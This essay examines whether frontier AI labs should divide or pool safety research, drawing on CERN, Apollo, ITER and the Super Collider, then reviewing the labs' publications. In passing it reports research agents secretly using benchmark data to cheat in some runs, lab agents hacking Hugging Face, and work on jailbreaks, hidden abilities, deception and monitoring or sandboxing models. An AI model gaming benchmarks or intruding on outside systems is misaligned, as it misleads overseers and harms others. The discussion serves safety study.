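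The labs have recently shown that they can agree on some things. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that talks with Anthropic and Google had been going on for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Information described the three labs' plan for a standards body, and the accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards and best practices. However, a standard for finished systems is easier to agree on than a research programme, because it doesn't require any lab to give up a line of work. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is sceptical about a joint project and remarks that the three labs could not even hold hands at the Delhi summit.

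Assigning roles arguably requires less agreement than setting a common agenda. The labs could keep their own priorities and agree only on a list of research areas and on who leads in each. That would reduce overlap, but it would not get anyone to cover areas that no lab wants. It might also entrench today's categories, such as interpretability and evaluation, and leave no one responsible for ideas that fit none of them. An explicit agreement to divide the work may raise problems under competition law.

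An outside body could fill the gaps instead, as the state would in the Foundation for American Innovation's plan. The essay favours an agenda that grows out of basic science but accepts that direction from above can succeed if the goal is right. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with clear safety objectives that still leaves room for pure research. This seems to me the best answer to the argument, because it concedes that rival labs are badly placed to set priorities for a whole field and leaves them the smaller job of working out who can best carry those priorities out.

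### What the arguments leave open

The case depends on numbers that reasoning alone can't supply. The example shows that 2/7, 6/11 and 1 are important values of *t*, but these thresholds come from its invented labs, and it doesn't show what *t* is for real ones. Reasoning also can't establish whether the labs differ in the ratios that matter, how much of their safety staff's time goes on model-specific work, or whether they would use any gain to move faster.

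Transfer is probably the easiest of these to study. One lab could apply another's published method to its own models and record how much work this saved compared with starting from scratch. It would have to repeat this for each line of research and include some of the other lab's unpublished failures.

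## What the history of CERN, Apollo and similar projects shows

Past projects show in what circumstances separate parties agreed to depend on one another, but they can't show how much of one lab's safety work another lab could use. CERN is a well-documented example of sharing, and Apollo of dividing one job among competing firms. ITER and the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, resembled CERN and Apollo in many ways but fared much worse.

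### How physicists and diplomats founded CERN

In 1947, a new accelerator in California began to yield discoveries, and European physicists realised that they would need such machines to keep up. By about 1950 it was clear that no European government would pay for one alone. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes how the laboratory brought together scientists looking for a way to get large equipment and statesmen looking for something that Europe could visibly do together.

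CERN's *Origins* credits the first official proposal to the French physicist Louis de Broglie, at a European cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949. De Broglie didn't attend, so Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission, read out his message. It proposed a laboratory with more money than any national laboratory could get. De Broglie didn't mention nuclear physics. His example of a successful shared institution was the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which has one narrow task.

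The physicists still had to choose a subject. Governments were willing to fund atomic energy but wanted to keep it secret and national. According to Kowarski, the solution was to pick a field close enough to nuclear energy to benefit national programmes, but far enough from uranium fission to avoid their secrets. High-energy physics met both requirements. The American physicist Isidor Rabi discussed it with Edoardo Amaldi, a leading Italian physicist, in June 1950, just before Rabi asked UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to support regional laboratories. A shared programme of AI safety research would need a subject that similarly helps the labs without exposing how they train their models. Evaluation is probably a better candidate than interpretability.

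Rabi had political reasons too. Krige argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that the laboratory advanced American scientific and foreign policy aims as well as restoring a European tradition.

Historians and enthusiasts disagree about who deserves the most credit for founding CERN. Khan (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, traces the project's earliest origin to a trip that Amaldi made to Massachusetts in July 1946. Seifert thinks Amaldi did most of the work and de Broglie contributed little beyond his name, but he calls his own essay close to propaganda. Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, replied to Khan and another correspondent that many people had launched the laboratory and all deserved credit.

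In May 1952 Amaldi became Secretary General of a provisional organisation whose senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven countries. He prepared the budget, hired people, collected contributions and coordinated four study groups. One group designed a fairly conventional accelerator that could start work early, and another studied how to build the world's biggest. A third planned the site, workshops and administration, and the fourth, led by Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, worked on theory. CERN assigned roles from the start, and this worked. But unlike leading AI labs, the groups weren't selling rival products, and all their work went into one laboratory.

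The sums for CERN grew in steps. After a meeting in December 1950, the Italian, French and Belgian governments pledged a total of about $10,000. The physicists then estimated that planning would cost $200,000 to $250,000. Eleven governments signed an agreement to set up the provisional organisation in February 1952, and enough of them ratified it within three months because it committed them to so little. By the spring of 1953, the estimate for the first seven years had reached 130 million Swiss francs.

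Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, but it didn't take effect until 29 September 1954. By then Amaldi's organisation already had 120 staff, had spent about 3.7 million francs and had started digging near Geneva, all of which would have been wasted if the states had failed to ratify. It finished the large accelerator in November 1959.

Kowarski attributes this head start to the founders' ambitious and sharply defined objective, scientists' participation in every stage of the planning, and a small-scale start that did not wait for the project's full legal structure. He writes as an insider, having directed one of the four groups. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), by a historian of science, treats the familiar story of the laboratory's birth as the "foundational myth" of European science diplomacy. Still, the dates and budgets in Kowarski's report support his point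 about starting small.

### Who pays, who decides and what the accelerators did

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) lists the machines its members agreed to build and gives their energies. One is a synchrotron of more than ten gigaelectronvolts. Each member state has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting and a new programme needs two-thirds of all members. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

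CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. For 2026, CERN lists 25 member states contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs, with Germany paying 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1 and France 13.0. Large contributors have some extra weight in the Finance Committee. For example, to recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed a simple majority of the states voting and at least 51 per cent of all contributions. The three largest contributors pay 48.5 per cent between them, so they could not block such a vote without a fourth country. Three labs would find it much harder to balance power this way, because any two could outvote the third.

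CERN's members kept their own laboratories when they pooled resources, although some had to give their national accelerators lower priority than the shared one. The convention lets members withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. CERN must try to avoid duplicating research in its members' laboratories, but only as far as its own aims allow. *The CERN Community; A Mechanism for Effective Global Collaboration?* (Robinson, 2019) attributes CERN's results to consensual governance and a light style of leadership, which would suit partners who can leave.

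CERN did less well where its members had competing plans. Around 1960, it hosted meetings about collaborating on fusion energy while Britain was setting up its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. National priorities undermined the collaboration, and CERN's involvement in fusion was brief. The position of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI is closer to this episode than to CERN's success with accelerators.

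Cost explains much of that success. Krige told the American Physical Society (APS) that European governments could afford high-energy physics only by pooling their resources. A large accelerator also can't be split up in practice, because half of one is useless. Once physicists had to share a machine, they had reason to agree on how to run experiments and check results. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026) describes how research groups grew from about ten people in the 1960s to thousands, and how every result they publish now depends on shared data, common standards and internal review.

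CERN's accelerators gave rival states a reason to work together, but the arrangement wasn't permanent. CERN formalised its cooperation with the Soviet Union in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), and signed a new agreement with Russia in 1993. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN (2023) announced that its cooperation with Russia and Belarus would end when their agreements expired in 2024. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports a contentious exception for one nuclear physics laboratory.

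### How NASA divided up Apollo

NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about $5.9 billion, more than 4 per cent of federal spending, as the agency worked to meet Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing. At the Apollo programme's height, some 400,000 people worked on it, roughly nine in ten of them at contractors and universities.

Apollo is the closest historical parallel to assigning roles to AI labs. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. North American also built the command module, Grumman built the lunar module, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance computer. The companies competed for other aerospace contracts, but they could work together on Apollo because NASA chose the roles, paid for the work, specified how the parts would fit together and judged the results.

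Apollo's contractors also needed less from one another than AI labs would. Grumman had to deliver a lunar module that met an agreed weight and fitted the agreed connections, but it didn't have to learn how Boeing designed a fuel tank and use that knowledge in its own rocket. Apollo therefore hardly faced the main uncertainty in dividing safety research, which is whether one lab's findings transfer to another.

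The Soviet lunar programme shows what can happen without a strong coordinator. Rival design bureaus argued over engines and rockets, and split money and talent between competing projects. The giant N1 rocket failed on all four flights. Poor coordination was only one cause, along with technical problems and a late start.

### Apollo's tests and the lessons of Challenger

Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 went around the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit in March 1969. Two months later, Apollo 10 took the lunar module to within fifteen kilometres of the Moon's surface in a full rehearsal for the landing. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes a system in which each mission had to meet criteria before the next could go ahead, and a contractor was never the only judge of its own hardware.

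The essay's claim that NASA skipped no step is too strong. Managers sent Apollo 8 to the Moon earlier than planned because the lunar module wasn't ready for the flight they had intended. They had also decided to fly all three stages of the Saturn V together on its first test, although engineers would normally have tested them one at a time. NASA was methodical but willing to combine or reorder steps to meet its deadline.

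On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Their cabin was filled with pure oxygen at high pressure and contained materials that burned easily, and its hatch opened inwards. Afterwards, NASA and North American fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and switched to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the pad. NASA flew no astronauts for about twenty months after the fire but kept testing rockets and spacecraft without crews.

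The Soviet Union also suspended crewed flights, for about eighteen months, after a cosmonaut died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967. The essay therefore draws a false contrast when it treats NASA's pause as a reason for its later success and says the Soviets failed because they never stopped. NASA's record before the fire was also worse than the essay implies. In late 1965 a senior NASA official sent North American a severe criticism of its work, and Congress found out about it only after the astronauts died. The outside scrutiny that changed the programme came partly from politicians, and only after the three deaths.

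The essay's warning comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, managers came to accept the erosion and overruled engineers who objected to the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100.

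According to the essay, frontier labs are repeating the pattern. Its main example is that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, a risk the company disclosed in its documentation. The essay recommends an independent body with the authority to stop a lab from moving to the next level of capability, and at least sixty working days for outside evaluators. These proposals are sensible, and the example raises a real conflict of interest, but one disclosed incident doesn't establish that safety standards are slipping across the industry.

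NASA ran both Apollo and the space shuttle. It still had contractors, review boards and a public mission in 1986, when its managers launched Challenger despite a known fault. Copying Apollo's structure would therefore not be enough to protect AI safety research. A lab that tested a rival's model could be more independent than the lab that built it, but only if its objections could delay a release.

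### ITER and the Super Collider

Robinson (2021), in *Big Science Collaborations; Lessons for Global Governance and Leadership*, describes the ITER fusion project, CERN and the International Space Station as lasting alliances among powers that are fierce rivals elsewhere. But ITER has struggled as an engineering project.

When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the fusion reactor to cost about €5 billion to build and to start up in 2016. In 2024 the organisation proposed starting research in 2034 and operating with the full fusion fuel in 2039. The delay and repairs added about another €5 billion. Most outside estimates now put the total above €20 billion, but nobody has an exact figure because each member pays for its own components and needn't publish the price.

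ITER's members supply about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components. They wanted their own industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided up some of the most difficult parts. Europe, for example, makes five of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, and South Korea makes the other four. In 2022 ITER disclosed that some sections didn't fit together accurately enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. A single buyer could have given the whole job to the best manufacturer, but ITER's central organisation can't simply reassign a member's contribution.

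ITER's members divided the work more by what each wanted to learn than by comparative advantage. Labs that negotiated roles among themselves could do the same. They would also need someone with the authority to reject poor work or reassign it to another lab.

The Superconducting Super Collider failed for other reasons. American physicists planned an 87-kilometre ring in Texas, far more powerful than any machine at CERN. In 1987 the government estimated the cost at $4.4 billion. By the time Congress cancelled the project, the cost had risen to about $12 billion, according to Martin and Halina in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. By then, builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

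Physicists in other fields helped turn Congress against the Superconducting Super Collider. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told legislators that particle physics had no special claim to so much money and that other fields produced more useful science for less. The planners had counted on contributions from foreign governments, which offered little for a machine meant to restore American leadership. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and saved money by putting it in a tunnel it already had.

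The two colliders had similar scientific aims, and much of the difference in their fates was due to politics and finance. Congress voted on the American project's funding each year, while CERN had a treaty, an existing laboratory and an agreed way of sharing costs among its members. Anderson's objection also applies to AI safety. If an expensive shared facility served only interpretability, evaluation or training methods, researchers in the other two fields would have reason to oppose it.

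### A historian's objections to the Manhattan and Apollo analogies

The essay that gives the Super Collider's final cost is a critique of AI analogies from August 2019. Joseph D. Martin is a historian of science and Marta Halina a philosopher of science. Durham University's repository holds their text, which first appeared on the website 3 Quarks Daily. They mention Apollo only in passing, as another famous project whose name lends authority to a proposal. Their detailed argument is about the Manhattan Project, and they identify five conditions for its success that AI lacked:

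1. Physicists had worked out the basic science before the project began.
2. The technical problem was difficult but clear, and the first test showed beyond doubt that the bomb worked.
3. Refugees from Europe had brought an unusual number of experts to the United States, where the war let the government gather them in one effort.
4. One state spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 money, on a single coordinated project.
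5. The scientists believed that they were racing Nazi Germany.

Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* supports the first point. It says the essential theory of the atomic bomb was complete by about the summer of 1942 and describes what followed as mostly engineering. The largest obstacle was separating the right kind of uranium. AI companies have since built very capable systems without a settled theory of intelligence, which weakens Martin and Halina's argument as a prediction about building AI. The argument remains strong for safety research, because much of that work is still trying to understand how such systems behave.

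The point about money is out of date. Large technology companies now spend far more than $30 billion a year on data centres, although only a small part of the computing power goes to safety research. The difference in urgency has also narrowed. In 2023 the heads of all three labs signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but competition among the labs works against this urgency.

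Secrecy is another difference between wartime and peacetime projects. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Manhattan Project cost five times its first estimate and that secrecy hid the overruns from most of Congress. The Super Collider's costs grew by a smaller factor, but in public, and Congress cancelled it. A safety programme that depended on public money and openness would have to survive the kind of scrutiny the Super Collider faced.

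Martin and Halina do accept one parallel with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built a weapon but couldn't control what governments did with it. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war and warned of an arms race. The government used it anyway. Researchers at AI labs could likewise develop good safety methods that executives or governments don't apply. Neither assigning roles to labs nor creating a pooled institution solves that problem unless it comes with some authority over how companies use their models.

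Another suggested comparison is the electrical grid. It grew piecemeal under private ownership, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work at scale. The grid is a better comparison for the AI industry than a secret weapons laboratory is, but it doesn't indicate who should do the research that regulators need.

### Four conditions and the labs

The projects had four things in common that could help explain how their participants worked together: an agreed goal, a known way to tell whether they had succeeded, a sponsor with no rival product, and a machine whose parts were of little use separately. The table compares the projects with safety research at the three labs on these points.

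| Condition | CERN | Apollo | ITER | Super Collider | Safety research at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Accelerators of stated energies | Moon landing and safe return | Fusion at a stated power | Collider of a stated energy | Only for narrow problems |
| Known test of success | Machine reaches its energy | Crew lands and returns | Reactor produces the power | Machine reaches its energy | Partial and disputed |
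| Sponsor with no rival product | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, if the labs are the sponsors |
| Indivisible instrument | Yes | Yes, once assembled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Success | Success | Long delays | Cancelled | Open |

AI labs could agree on a safety goal if it were narrow enough. For example, they could agree to build a reliable test for whether a model is hiding an ability, and divide up the work. Kowarski thought that one huge machine inspired people more than "the future of physical research in abstracto". AI safety researchers come from several disciplines, whereas CERN Courier points out that CERN's founders shared a single one and included people who could enlist diplomats.

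A more serious obstacle is that success in AI safety is harder to verify than success in spaceflight. Anyone can see whether a spacecraft brought its crew home, but a dangerous AI model may behave well in every test and fail later in a situation nobody tried. A long run without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. For now, assigning labs different roles is best suited to research whose results another lab can check on its own models.

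The labs clearly fail the condition on sponsors. NASA could compare Boeing's work with Grumman's because it competed with neither company. If OpenAI judged Anthropic's work, or decided which research Google DeepMind should give up, it would be making decisions about a competitor. A government or an independent funder could take NASA's place if it had enough expertise to reject bad work and enough money to influence the labs.

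The labs don't need a shared machine either. CERN's founders were physicists who couldn't get an accelerator any other way. Each of the three labs already trains its own models and has its own computing power. Computing power can be split into many useful pieces, and a copy of a model works as well as the original. Academic researchers are much more like the European physicists of 1950, so the CERN model suits researchers outside the labs better than the labs themselves. Those researchers could share computing power and access to models.

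### Few cases, all of them famous

Four projects, or five with the Manhattan Project, are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Writers on AI chose CERN and Apollo because they were famous successes, and hardly anyone studies the many joint laboratories that governments discussed but never built. The conditions are not sufficient, since the Superconducting Super Collider met all four and still failed.

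Scholars of the successes also emphasise different causes. Robinson argues that collaboration comes mainly from shifts in the core interests of major powers and from organisations uniting around common goals, supported by innovative leadership and funding. Engelen and 't Hart attribute CERN's record to its institutional design, governance, leadership and resilient collaboration. Because all of these were present at once, a single history can't show which mattered most.

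The sponsors were states, which could raise taxes, sign treaties and wait decades for a result, and particle physics earned them no revenue that a partner might take away. A closer comparison for competing companies is Sematech, a consortium that fourteen American chip makers founded in 1987 with half its early money from the federal government. Its members first meant to develop manufacturing processes together, but they didn't want to share their best methods with rivals, so they worked instead on improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. If AI labs behaved the same way, they would share testing tools much more readily than research on their own models.

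## What the labs' research records show about their strengths

The case for giving the labs different roles depends on them being good at different kinds of safety research, which their records only partly support. Anthropic has done much more interpretability work than the other two, but all three now spend much of their effort on the same problems.

### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, and also a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the 80 papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, then used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the best-fitting of eleven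 research areas.

| Area | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
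| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build a model with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 | 1% |
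| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

The clearest difference between the labs was in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers in this area, although their own total for the area is 19. On either figure, Anthropic wrote about two-thirds. They suggest that Anthropic's focus on interpretability may have more to do with its values and history than with commercial incentives. Google DeepMind also stood out for running a competition on unlearning that drew more than a thousand teams, and for having a team for game theory and multi-agent research.

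All three companies had much the same incentives. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful to customers, which helps explain why that area came first. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected unless governments, academics or charities paid for the work.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic for at least two of the three. Anthropic has since used model organisms to test its own arguments that its models are safe. Its *Alignment Science Blog* also lists a study that found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Anthropic's researchers took up these subjects without being assigned them, as the problems became more pressing, though a few projects don't cover them fully.

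### What a paper count leaves out

Labs don't publish everything they learn, sometimes because a safety finding may help a foreign government or help a competitor improve its products, and sometimes because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness is the most under-reported area, because explaining a defence can help attackers get around it. Their search also missed some relevant work. For example, Google DeepMind had published tests of how AI agents cooperate, but these fell outside the search rules, so multi-agent safety scored zero.

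A complete count would still measure output rather than potential, so it couldn't establish comparative advantage. Anthropic may publish the most on interpretability because its researchers are unusually good at it, or because its founders cared about the subject and hired for it. If hiring is the explanation, another lab could do as well with similar staff and money.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

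Anthropic now routinely uses interpretability to check its models. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says that all its recent system cards (the documents that accompany new models) include interpretability evidence. But one of its most striking recent results is in automating safety research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in small models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

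Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on a single chip, and shared their results. A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The score combined several benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them got zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

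Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also worked on unseen benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Together they covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison unfairly favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the human researchers could not. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with an average of 20 per cent for six human proposals, but says that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

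Even with those reservations, the result weakens the case for basing roles on staff expertise. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Anthropic has also released the code. Any lab with a strong model and enough computing power might therefore be able to enter a new line of research quickly.

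In the study's main experiment, the agents worked on small models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, so one company's system can find a fix for another company's model, at least where good benchmarks exist. In a further test on an early version of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training, which a rival would need to know before relying on them.

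Not all safety research has such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading a lab to conclude wrongly that it had succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid this problem, but still caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data. Human judgement, and so a lab's particular expertise, probably still matters most for problems that are hard to measure.

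### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's recent safety publications are mostly about containing and monitoring models. In July 2026 its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

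The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend unalterable records of agents' activity and an alarm that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was monitoring all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools. It was relying heavily on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, because it couldn't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. That is the idea behind control, an area in which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers. But these documents are mostly operating rules, and they show OpenAI's needs more clearly than its strengths.

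Google DeepMind set out a broader technical agenda in April 2025, covering deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The agenda proposes two defences against misalignment. Better training and oversight should help people supervise models that outperform them, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if training fails.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a useful negative result the month before. Anthropic's researchers had helped to popularise sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a model. The Google DeepMind team found that the tool did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and gave it lower priority. Google DeepMind could run this check only because it had kept its own interpretability researchers, which supports the earlier argument for some deliberate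 overlap between labs.

### Similar safeguards, different research

*All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the labs' 2025 safety frameworks and finds that they have similar "bones". They track largely the same areas (biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research) and give more attention to misuse than to misalignment. Google DeepMind's framework required an approved safety case before the general release of a sufficiently dangerous model, and Anthropic's required a similar argument about misalignment once a model reached certain capabilities. By adopting safety cases for training, OpenAI has extended an idea that its rivals already used.

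Anthropic and OpenAI have also adopted similar methods. Both use AI to attack their own defences, and both rely on models revealing bad intentions in their written reasoning, where a monitor can spot them. This isn't surprising, since the labs sell similar products and face similar risks. Anthropic says it publishes its goals partly in the hope of inspiring other developers.

The labs therefore seem to be converging in how they test, monitor and contain their own models, though their more exploratory research still differs in emphasis. This evidence comes from only a few publications per lab, and frameworks written with regulators in mind may look more alike than the research behind them. If the labs are converging, there is less scope to assign them different roles, because each has to test, monitor and contain its own models anyway.

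### Where safety researchers choose to work

A lab's record also depends on who wants to work there. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu, a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, argues that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. He reasons that Google has plenty of talent and owns its computers, so DeepMind may well build the most capable models and will need a strong safety department. Anthropic rents its computing power, and a supplier such as Amazon might stop renting to it in order to compete with it.

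Xu also thinks that Anthropic has the stronger safety culture, which makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work and may attract more of them than would be best overall. Location also played a part, because Google DeepMind had only recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xu had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but he had no first-hand evidence. He concedes that safety work at Google DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy, which may make it less productive.

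Several people replied that concentrating researchers has benefits, such as letting strong researchers learn from one another. One guessed that Anthropic also gives its safety staff more computing power per person. Another considered DeepMind's culture beyond repair and thought it better to have at least one lab with a good culture. Others defended DeepMind, arguing that published research is valuable wherever people do it and that the lab had thought more about international coordination. At least one person who welcomed Xu's post worked on DeepMind's safety team and was recruiting for it.

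The exchange rests on impressions, since nobody in it gives staff numbers or compares what researchers achieve at each lab. One of Xu's reasons has weakened, because Anthropic referred in its October 2026 roadmap update to its growing construction of its own data centres. The argument that researchers work better together is still among the stronger ones for specialisation, since it would favour gathering the experts in each line of research at one lab. But a member of Google DeepMind's alignment team replied to Xu that every lab needs a good safety team, which is closer to requiring a minimum effort from each.

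A lab can also lose expertise when researchers leave. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which published experiments in December 2023 on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. He moved to Anthropic in 2024. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, later set AI agents to work on the same problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Anthropic presented the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a co-author of the August study, had also worked on the OpenAI experiments. If OpenAI had been permanently assigned this subject in 2023, it would have kept the role after losing some of the people best able to fill it.

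### OpenAI's four-year deadline

Of the three labs, OpenAI has come closest to an Apollo programme for safety research, with its Superalignment team. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at enormous scale. OpenAI also intended to share the results widely and considered it an important part of the work to help align other companies' models.

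In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its secured computing power, but six unnamed sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never delivered anything close to that. The team meant to receive this computing power got its share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

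The promise was also vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The goal had no agreed test of success either. OpenAI said solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had done so.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Company politics may explain part of the failure. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after Altman returned, though one said it had been a problem from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's criticism by promising to keep improving the company's safety work, with more emphasis on testing the models it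 was already developing.

Anthropic's automated researchers have since achieved part of the team's goal, on faults that benchmarks can measure and well before the original deadline of July 2027. People elsewhere can therefore continue work on a goal after the lab that set it has stopped, provided they are free to take it up. The episode also suggests that any lab with an assigned role would need a budget that its product teams couldn't claim.

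### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Anthropic's "moonshot R&D" projects are smaller and concern the security of its own systems. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original promise, made in February 2026, to start one to three projects by 1 April and get a working answer from each within six months. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* criticised the roadmap because this was its most concrete near-term commitment on security.

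Anthropic chose two projects. One was a small trial of working under extreme security, including isolated networks, to find out how much it would slow staff down. The other was a method of signing a model's outputs to show which set of weights produced them, so the company could detect tampering.

Within weeks, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the security trial from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within the next one or two years. In October it reported prototypes for both projects. The security trial team had measured the loss of productivity but done little of the planned work on physical security. The signing system was running on all internal model traffic and had detected one rare, harmless error.

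According to the Apollo essay, NASA never redefined a milestone to suit its schedule. Anthropic falls short of that standard, as NASA did with Apollo 8, but Anthropic did publish its changes and the reasons for them.

Another goal on the roadmap had a clearer test, and Anthropic met it almost three months early. The company wanted an automated system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, at finding jailbreaks. It compared the two on eight questions, using three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks or months. Anthropic reported the result in a short progress note and promised a fuller post later, so a count of research papers would not include it.

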